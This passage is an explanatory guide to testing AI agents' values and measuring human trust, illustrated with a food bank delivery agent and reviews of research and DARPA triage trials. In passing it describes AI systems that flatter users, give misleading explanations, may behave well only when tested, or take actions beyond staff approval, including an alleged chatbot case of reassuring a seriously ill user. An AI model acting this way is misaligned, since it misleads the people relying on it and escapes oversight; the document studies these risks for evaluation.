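Dong and colleagues then gave three models a target ranking of five moral values. With the ranking in the prompt, an average of 1.3 values were in the right place, compared with one expected by chance. With the ranking in a skill, a set of instructions embedded in the framework, the average was 3.7, and GPT-5.4 matched the whole ranking. The 3.7 average uses the best of three frameworks for each model, but the researchers tested the prompt only in the basic one, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of skills. Even so, the food bank should test the complete system it will use, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the framework.

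Asking about values immediately before a task can also change how a model performs it. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions in a specific task and then gave them the task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' stated intentions predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict human behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.40 across three tasks. In a fourth task, on implicit bias, stronger stated intentions to avoid bias correlated with more stereotyped choices.

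When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation between the models' self-descriptions and their behaviour fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with others' opinions, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. Giving the models a character to play made their self-descriptions more consistent but did not make their behaviour match. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend testing statements and behaviour in separate sessions.

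A careless test can also find a gap between an agent's words and actions that isn't there. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) used software to search two models' free text for their stated decisions, and the models' actions appeared to contradict those decisions 26% and 22% of the time. When the models labeled their decisions explicitly, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The software had often picked out the wrong option from the several that the models mentioned while reasoning.

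If one model both proposes and checks plans, the food bank should test it in both roles. *VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared what models produce with how they judge it under the same principles, and found discrepancies that tests of output alone had missed.

### Results for each subgroup

An agent that agrees with members' judgements 90% of the time overall could agree with a tenth of the community only 50% of the time and with everyone else about 94.4% of the time. If each case offers two plans, 50% is no better than tossing a coin. An overall measure such as representativeness would not reveal this difference between groups.

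A test that samples groups in proportion to their size may also include too few judgements from the smaller group to detect the problem. Out of 200 judgements, 20 would come from that group. An observed agreement of 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. With 100 judgements from the group, the standard error falls to 5 points. The food bank should choose the subgroups before the test, such as districts without a pantry or families who eat only halal food. If it searches dozens of groups afterwards, some will appear badly served just by chance.

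Models can perform unevenly on tasks drawn from online communities. *CommunityBench* gave 17 models four tasks based on Reddit posts, each with about four possible replies.

| Task | Measure | Best score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the reply the community preferred | Accuracy (guessing gives about 25%) | 40% (DeepSeek-V3) | 39% |
| Predict how support was divided among the replies | Rank agreement (0 is none, 1 is perfect) | 0.17 (Grok-4) | 0.14 |
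| Identify the community from its preferences | Accuracy | 84% (GPT-4o) | 84% |
| Write a reply in the community's manner | Rating by AI judges | 812 (DeepSeek-R1) | 256 |

The 84% is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4o still reached 92% of its full accuracy without any information about the preferences, so it mostly recognised communities from the text. A model can also write like a member without knowing what members prefer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best replies but picked the preferred one only 32% of the time, although a limit on output length may have cut its reasoning short. Accuracy was lower for small communities than for popular ones. Newer models may do better. Like VASTU, the benchmark uses votes as a stand-in for values.

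*Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested whether models can predict how a community reacts to particular events. The researchers collected 9,947 comments from 207 Reddit communities on news articles about COVID-19 in 2020. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each wrote one comment per post under three conditions: with only the article, with the article and the community's name, or with both of these, the community's description and an instruction to reason step by step.

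Information about the community generally brought the predicted overall profile closer to the real one, but predicted reactions to single events improved little, if at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the community's attitude 59% of the time from the article alone, 63% with the community's name, and 62% with the description and reasoning. Even the tone of the community's own top comment matched that attitude only 68% of the time, so this measure left little room for improvement.

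The difference is clearer with sarcasm. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 35% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's when it saw only the article. Adding the description and reasoning brought the model's share down to 23%, but its comments matched the tone of real ones no more often than before, so it was no better at judging when to be sarcastic. Similarly, a van agent could give each district the right share of deliveries over a year and still fail to respond in the week when a pantry's freezer broke.

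When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a community's name and description and told to reason, it matched the tone of 71 communities better and 103 worse than when it saw only the article. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved for 88 communities and got worse for 88. Wen and colleagues had only about 11 posts per community, so many of these changes may be due to chance. Still, a food bank that adds a description of its community to the prompt should check every subgroup again, because a better average doesn't mean that every subgroup improved.

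### Testing an explanation

If the agent says it sent the van north because need is greatest there, changing the need should change the decision. Where the agent stores a weight, staff can lower it. In the earlier example, the agent should still favour the hungriest district when the weight on need falls from 0.6 to 0.55, but switch plans when it falls to 0.4. Where a language model has no stored weight, staff can edit the facts, for example by changing "200 families without food" to "20" and nothing else in the message. They should also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the pantry manager's name, and check that the decision stays the same.

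Running each version of a prompt once isn't enough because a model's answers vary. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) sampled 30 responses to each version. In 26 of 30 responses to one prompt, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers a piece of code could produce. Renaming the code's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error to one response in 30. This supports the explanation that the names had misled the model, but the paper doesn't treat such explanations as the full truth because they may miss other causes.

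An unchanged decision is also ambiguous. If the north is both the hungriest district and the one that has waited longest, either reason alone could be enough to send the van there, so staff should change each reason separately and then both together.

A model's explanation of its answer can help predict how it will answer a similar case, but some explanations mislead. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five AI models predicted how each tested model would answer a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Seeing the explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in the predictors' accuracy. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new case wrong.

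In one of these cases, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A food bank can run the same kind of test by swapping the names or religions of two districts while keeping their needs the same.

Some agents fill in a checklist before they decide, but the decision may not change when staff correct the checklist. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited such checklists and similar records in four tasks where the entries fully determined the right answer. They tested 12 openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, and the models often kept their old answer after an edit. In three of the tasks, the answer followed from the checklist before the edit but not after it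 in an average of 18 to 23 percent of cases.

Stronger instructions to follow the checklist had mixed effects. When the model passed the checklist to a program that computed the answer, the gap usually fell below 3 points. This is good evidence for letting a program apply the community's weights, but staff still have to test the scores the language model gives the program.

Examining a model's internal activity cannot yet replace these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools for doing this, and none of them helped it predict which edits would change the model's behaviour.

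### What behaviour cannot show

If the agent makes no mistakes in 100 representative test cases, its true error rate could still be about 3%, or 30 bad decisions in 1,000 deliveries. The test may also not cover rare events such as a flood or a sudden factory closure. An agent that can recognise a test could behave well only while it is being tested.

Different value systems can produce the same choices in every case tested, so passing the tests doesn't prove that the agent uses the values it states. Changing one value at a time rules out some alternatives, but nobody can try every combination. Passing also doesn't show whether dispatchers and families will trust the agent.

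Testing an agent's behaviour cannot show that its values were well chosen. Suppose the food bank gave only registered pantries a say in the values, and they agreed that registered pantries should always come first. An agent that followed this rule would pass every test based on it, while families in the two districts without a pantry got nothing. Somebody has to ask those families to find the fault, and the food bank has to be willing to change the rule to fix it.

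## Measuring trust and trustworthiness in human–AI teams

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent, while trustworthiness is whether the agent deserves it. A food bank has to measure both, because an agent that passes every test of its behaviour can still be of little use if the dispatcher overrides it each morning, and a worse agent can do more harm if the dispatcher accepts whatever it proposes. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024), a podcast from the US military's research agency, describes the goal as AI that "we're willing to trust" without being foolish to do so.

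### Ratings, reliance and delegation

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I would trust this agent to plan deliveries", usually on a scale of five or seven points. These ratings are easy to collect, but what people say about an agent may differ from how they use it.

Reliance is what people do with the agent's advice. To measure it, the food bank could have the dispatcher write a plan each morning before seeing the agent's. Suppose the two plans match on 85 of 100 mornings, and the dispatcher switches to the agent's plan on 5 of the other 15. The final agreement rate is 90%, but 85 of those 90 matches existed before the dispatcher saw the agent's plan. The switch rate, 5 out of 15 or 33%, is better evidence of reliance.

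Delegating a decision requires more trust than keeping the final say, because the person gives up the chance to correct it. Researchers often measure willingness to delegate by showing people the past decisions of two decision-makers and asking which one they would put in charge.

The three measures can give different results. A dispatcher may rate the agent highly and still check every plan, or distrust it and follow it anyway for lack of time. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), which collected data on 810 participants, links how much people rely on AI to how they usually make decisions. A food bank with two dispatchers should therefore look at each one's record separately.

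### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the agent performs. The table below covers another 100 mornings. The agent's plan fitted the members' agreed value system on 80 of them.

| | Agent's plan fits the agreed values | Agent's plan does not fit them |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher follows the plan | 64 (warranted reliance) | 16 (unwarranted reliance) |
| Dispatcher overrides the plan | 16 (unwarranted override) | 4 (warranted override) |

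A dispatcher can follow an agent's plans exactly as often as the agent is right and still be unable to tell its good plans from its bad ones. Suppose that over 100 mornings the agent proposes 80 good plans and 20 bad ones, and the dispatcher follows 64 of the good plans and 16 of the bad ones, or 80% of each. A colleague who followed 76 good plans and 4 bad ones would be much better at telling them apart, but would have the same overall rate and might give the agent the same rating.

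Telling the first dispatcher to trust the agent more, or less, would only trade one kind of error for the other. Following every plan would mean accepting all 20 bad ones, and following none would mean rejecting 80 good ones. The dispatcher would benefit more from knowing when the agent tends to fail, for example when a pantry reports a shortage in a short message.

Filling in this table requires a standard for what counts as a good plan. The food bank has one because its members agreed on their values. In some fields, experts disagree about the right answer, so researchers there have looked at whether trust can instead be based on the agent sharing the values of the person who relies on it.

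### Do people trust agents that share their values?

Earlier research had found that people trust a public agency more when they think it shares their values. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tested the same idea with artificial agents. Their 89 participants, aged 22 to 32, filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values. For each person, the researchers designed five agents. One expressed the person's two highest-ranked values, the next the third and fourth, and so on down to the two lowest.

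Participants then imagined entering a building to rescue a hostage. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, so they did not differ in competence. Each then added advice that reflected its values. An agent that valued security and self-direction, for example, advised handing the kidnapper to the police but left the choice of equipment to the participant. Participants rated how similar each agent's values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

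The design did not work as planned, because participants saw the agents with their second and third pairs of values as more similar to themselves than the agent with their top pair. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore dropped the five categories and compared the ratings directly. Perceived similarity and trust correlated at 0.46, and similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust.

This clear association doesn't show that giving an agent a person's values makes the person trust it. The influence may run the other way, since someone who likes an agent's advice may assume it shares their values. Builders can learn from the failure. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that people's highest values in life, such as self-direction, mattered less in a hostage rescue than security did. They also found that participants sometimes read different values into the advice than the researchers had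 intended. A van agent that matched a dispatcher's general values might fail in the same way if those values had little to do with food.

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, controlled similarity more closely by defining it by choices. In four scenarios, 263 civilians with no medical training decided which of two casualties to treat. They then saw a hypothetical decision-maker face a similar case and make either the same choice or the opposite one.

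A decision-maker who made the same choice as the participant had 1.87 times the odds of a higher trust rating. For example, if 40% of people would give a good rating to a decision-maker who chose differently from them, about 55% would give one to a decision-maker who chose the same. Matching choices correlated less strongly with trust than in the hostage study, at 0.22 for participants from a crowd-work site and 0.15 for those from Reddit.

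Smith and colleagues also varied whether the decision-maker explained itself. They found no statistically significant effects of explanations, and in their estimates explanations made less difference when the participant already agreed with the choice. These results do not support the claim in their abstract that explanations helped most in that case.

### In the Moment

The civilian experiment was a pilot for In the Moment, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It deals with decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly right, such as whom to treat first after an explosion. *In The Moment*, DARPA's 2022 call for proposals, states that developers usually justify trust in a system by comparing its answers with correct ones. Where no correct answers exist, it proposes to justify trust by showing that the system has the same key attributes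 as a trusted person.

The eventual aim is a system that decides without human supervision. One of DARPA's examples is a field hospital run by a senior trauma surgeon, who would probably be held responsible for whatever the system did. The surgeon would answer questions before using the system, and the system would adjust to how the surgeon makes decisions.

DARPA (2023) divided the work among several organisations. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide, the software company Kitware and the research institute Parallax build the algorithms, and the contractor CACI runs the evaluation. The call's rules barred the evaluator from doing either of the other jobs.

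### Attributes and the alignment score

The evaluation team's slides, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four attributes:

- Merit focus is how far a medic puts patients first or last according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far a medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own military unit.
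- Personal safety is how far a medic puts their own safety first in the face of danger.
- Search or stay is how far a medic looks for more casualties instead of treating the current ones.

These attributes describe how medics decide, which may not be how they should decide. An AI aligned with a medic who favours their own unit will also favour that unit, and many people would object to that however much the medic trusted the AI.

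An alignment score measures how closely an AI matches its target, usually from 0 to 1. Kitware (2025) calculates it as 1 minus the gap between the AI's average value on an attribute and the target value. If a medic's merit focus is 0.7 and the AI's choices average 0.4, the score is 0.7. But averages can hide large differences between cases. An AI that ignored merit in half of its cases and decided the other half on merit alone would average 0.5, so it would score a perfect 1 against a medic who always gave merit a moderate weight of 0.5.

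DARPA's call also allows the target to be a group. An algorithm scores well if its attributes fall where the trusted experts' attributes cluster. DARPA expects the evaluator to supply perhaps three to five experts, so whoever picks them strongly influences what counts as aligned.

### Blind tests of delegation

DARPA (2022) planned to test delegation by showing triage professionals the decisions of an aligned algorithm, an ordinary baseline algorithm and a human. Without knowing the source of each decision, the professionals would say which decision-maker they would put in charge. Hiding the source prevents a general liking or dislike of machines from affecting their choice. Including a human shows whether people would still prefer a person's decisions to those of the best algorithm.

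The call set two main targets for trust. People should prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline 60% of the time in the first phase and 85% in the second (80% in another passage of the call). The alignment score should also match people's trust ratings. The target for their intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree, was 0.3 at first and 0.5 later.

McVay and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each participant first completed an assessment of the attributes. The researchers then selected the AI targets most and least like that participant, and showed the participant the decisions of an aligned, a misaligned and a baseline AI.

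| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation of alignment with trust, one attribute at a time | 0.22 |
| Correlation of alignment with trust, several attributes together | 0.23 |
| Forced choices in which participants preferred the aligned AI to the baseline | 85% |

Ratings and forced choices give very different results, partly because a forced choice magnifies small differences. A medic who would rate one AI 3.2 out of 5 and another 3.0 will pick the first every time, and must pick one even if they trust neither. The food bank should therefore add "neither of them" as an option in any forced-choice question.

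Correlations of 0.22 and 0.23 mean that alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The team deliberately used the most and least similar targets, which tends to raise a correlation, so alignment might matter even less among AIs that differed less. DARPA's target of 0.3 is for a different statistic, so these correlations cannot be judged against it. The 85% equals the target for the second phase, but the slides include no comparison with a human decision-maker and no indication of whether participants knew they were judging AI.

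Other work from the programme reached a similar result. According to a summary by Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) found that both crowd workers and military triage experts were more willing to trust and delegate to an AI they saw as deciding the way they would.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* claims that its aligned systems received higher trust ratings than baseline models in the first phase, but gives no figures. The evaluation team's correlations are consistent with that claim but do not show how much higher the ratings were, because the slides give no average rating for either kind of system.

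None of this shows that the aligned AI made better decisions. In *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, McVay and de Visser (2025) treat whether an aligned system is better and whether users trust it more as questions researchers must evaluate, and note that most work goes into training rather than evaluation. Even where experts disagree about priorities, an AI can make plain mistakes that the attributes do not cover, such as misreading a pulse.

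### The British trials

In October 2025, British military medics took part in trials based on the same methods, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence science laboratory (Dstl), researchers measured each medic's priorities first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The attributes included merit, affiliation, and how much weight a medic gave to a patient's likely quality of life and remaining years.

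An AI played a lead medic whose priorities matched or clashed with the participant's. Participants reviewed the medic's responses and decided whether they would delegate to the medic. The researchers told them only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

Concealing that the lead medic was an AI isolates the effect of shared priorities, because participants could not rate it lower for being a machine. Concealment also limits how well their answers predict real use, where medics would know about the AI and may refuse to delegate to it even if they would delegate to a like-minded colleague who made identical choices. To measure the effect of knowing, researchers would have to show two groups the same decisions and tell only one group that an AI made them. Dstl published its account in March 2026 without results, so the trials do not yet support or contradict the American findings.

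### AI that reasons as people do

An agent can make the same choices as its user for different reasons. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that for high-stakes decisions, some people will trust an AI only if it also reasons as they do and reports that reasoning truthfully.

In one survey, 150 Americans considered three imaginary systems that were described as equally accurate. One reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person, one explained itself accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one could not explain how it reached its answers. Of the participants, 86.6% said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like system.

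That question is a weak test. When participants chose among the systems for 16 particular uses, a statistically significant majority chose the human-like one for only five. These included advice on moral dilemmas, the allocation of medical resources, bail decisions and military targeting. For weather forecasts and scheduling meetings, many people had no preference. The wording may also have favored the human-like system, since few people would choose something that might feel "foreign" over something "thoughtful" and "informed". Because the survey held accuracy equal, it does not show how much accuracy people would give up for familiar reasoning.

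Keswani and colleagues also raise a problem for agents that learn values from choices. Many tools, including WeBuildAI, model a person's judgement as a weighted sum without testing whether people think that way. In interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, many people instead described rules with thresholds. An agent that uses a weighted sum might match such a person's decisions in most ordinary cases, and the dispatcher would learn to trust it from those cases. The agent might then break one of the person's thresholds in an unusual case.

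### Trust for the wrong reasons

People's trust in an AI responds to its merit when they have evidence of it. In *The algorithm will see you now?*, Wadley reports a study in which American adults were more likely to choose a medical AI if it performed better, had official approval or worked with a clinician present. But dispatchers seldom see performance figures and may rely on other cues instead.

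One such cue is how human the system seems. *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (MDLinx, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania State University experiment in which people consulted an AI-powered doctor, and a separate chatbot then agreed or disagreed with the doctor's recommendation. Agreement raised people's confidence in the recommendation, while disagreement made the doctor seem lazier and the medicine less certain. Both effects appeared only when people perceived the doctor as more human-like.

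A second opinion is good evidence if the two advisers make their mistakes independently. Two chatbots built on the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement would reassure a patient more than it should.

People can also trust advice because it sounds right. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports that the intuitiveness of the advice matters most. Intuitive advice is often sound, but an agent is most useful when it notices something the dispatcher would have missed, and its advice may then seem least intuitive.

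The food bank can test the effect of such cues by varying them while keeping the plans the same. It could give the agent a human name and a friendly manner in half of the test cases, and a plain label in the other half. If the dispatcher follows more of the bad plans when the agent has the name and friendly manner, those cues are creating unwarranted reliance and the food bank should drop them.

### An agent that merely agrees

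If shared values increase trust, a builder could win trust with an agent that tells people what they want to hear. The experiments do not rule this out. In the civilian pilot, sharing a participant's priorities meant only making the same choice as the participant.

An agent that acts on a person's values will sometimes contradict that person. Suppose the members have agreed to put need first, and the dispatcher's own first plan does so on 80 of 100 mornings. On the other 20, the dispatcher is tired or in a hurry and picks a nearby district that needs less.

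| Agent | Matches the dispatcher's first plan | Matches the agreed values |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the dispatcher | 100 | 80 |
| Follows the agreed values | 80 | 100 |

A score based on the dispatcher's choices would favour the agent that copies them. The dispatcher would probably trust that agent more as well, although it adds nothing to what the dispatcher would have done alone. Keswani and colleagues' survey suggests that it would be better to compare the agent's decisions with those the dispatcher would make "with sufficient time and information". More than a quarter of the participants considered it essential that an AI decide as they would under those conditions, and about another quarter considered it very desirable. An agent that meets this standard has to disagree with a dispatcher who lacks enough time or information.

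An agent that agrees too much with its user can be dangerous. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* (Yarza Navarro-Schär) describes a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of repeatedly calling his symptoms harmless and supporting his decision to stay at home, while people around him urged him to go to hospital. He ended up in intensive care with a blood clot in the lungs. These are allegations, but they show how an agent could reinforce a choice that goes against the user's interest in staying alive. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that an aligned agent will often need to estimate whether its user trusts it too much and, if so, push back.

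Builders can change the tests to distinguish shared values from flattery. The agent should commit to a plan before it sees the dispatcher's. Staff can also send it the same facts twice, noting once that the dispatcher favours the north and once that the dispatcher favours the south, and check that its plan stays the same. In some test cases, the dispatcher's plan should break the agreed values, so that staff can count how often the agent objects. If the dispatcher's trust rating falls after justified objections, the rating partly measures how pleasant the agent is to work with.

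The dispatcher's trust is also a poor guide to whether the agent serves families the dispatcher never meets. The food bank should ask those families whether they trust the agent and, more importantly, record whether the food arrives.

### When delegation makes sense

Measures of trust show whether people are willing to delegate, but not whether they should. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical theory in which the answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the delegator's, and its reach, meaning the options open to it.

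One example shows how accuracy can make up for imperfect values. Alice can open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Opening it would lose her $12.50 on average, so she leaves it shut. Bob learns one amount that the box does not contain. Unlike Alice, he values each sum by its square root, so a loss of $400 counts as −20 and a gain of $25 as 5.

| Who decides | Alice's average result |
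|---|---|
| Alice | $0 |
| Bob, if he had Alice's values | $29.17 |
| Bob, with his own values | $22.92 |

If Bob had Alice's values, he would open the box only when he had ruled out the $400 loss. With his own values, he also opens it when he has ruled out the $25, because −20 + 10 + 15 is above zero. Alice loses on average when he does this, because −400 + 100 + 225 is well below zero. Bob's different values cost her $6.25 on average, but his knowledge is worth more than that to her, so she does better by delegating to him than by deciding alone.

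Herrmann and colleagues add a $50 fee for Bob and conclude that Alice should still delegate. In money terms she should not, because after the fee she would lose about $27 on average. Delegating to Bob pays only if he charges less than $22.92.

Reach can also be decisive. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can choose from three boxes, while Bob can choose from those three and two better ones. If both choose sensibly, Alice gains an average of 0.67 per box and Bob gains 1.9. Similarly, a van agent that can contact every neighbouring food bank at five in the morning has options that no dispatcher has. Herrmann and colleagues warn that reach can also make things much worse. The same agent could promise the food bank's reserve to others before any staff were awake.

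Handing over every possible decision is much harder to justify. Even when the agent shares the dispatcher's values, the dispatcher must trust its beliefs completely. If the dispatcher learns that the agent expects at least 50 families at a stop, the dispatcher must also expect at least 50, and the same must hold for anything else the agent might estimate. Herrmann and colleagues prove a further condition for cases where the agent's values may differ from the dispatcher's. If the dispatcher would prefer one plan to another after learning what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer that plan too.

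The condition is strict because "every possible decision" includes the ones on which the two would disagree. Suppose a dispatcher gives need a weight of 0.6 and equal treatment 0.4, while an agent uses 0.55 and 0.45. Both prefer plan A, which sends everything to the hungriest district, to plan C, which sends every district the same load. Another plan scores 0.4 on need and 0.85 on equal treatment. The dispatcher gives plan A 0.62 and the new plan 0.58, but the agent gives them about 0.59 and 0.60, so it chooses the new plan. Any difference in weights will make them disagree about some pair of plans.

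In this case the loss from the mistake is only 0.04 by the dispatcher's own standard. The theorem shows that a good record on one kind of decision cannot justify handing over all the others. Because it counts any loss as a failure, however small, it does not show that delegating everything would be a disaster. The theory assumes that the person and the agent both maximise expected utility, which language models do not reliably do. Herrmann and colleagues reply that delegation is even harder to justify when an agent's objectives are unclear.

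Of the three factors, the triage experiments mainly tested whether an AI shared the participants' priorities. Participants had little evidence about its accuracy and did not see what it might do with wider powers. The food bank can learn about its agent's accuracy by keeping the table of followed and overridden plans, and it can limit what the agent can do in its software.

The food bank can also learn by delegating a little at a time. Herrmann and colleagues describe repeated delegation as trial and error, in which a person tries both options and gradually favours the one with better results. They add that this works less well as the stakes rise, because a single error may do too much harm. The food bank could begin by letting the agent choose delivery times within a district, where a mistake would only mean a delivery at an inconvenient hour. If the agent does this well, it could then choose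 the order of stops, while the dispatcher still approves any plan that would leave a district without food.
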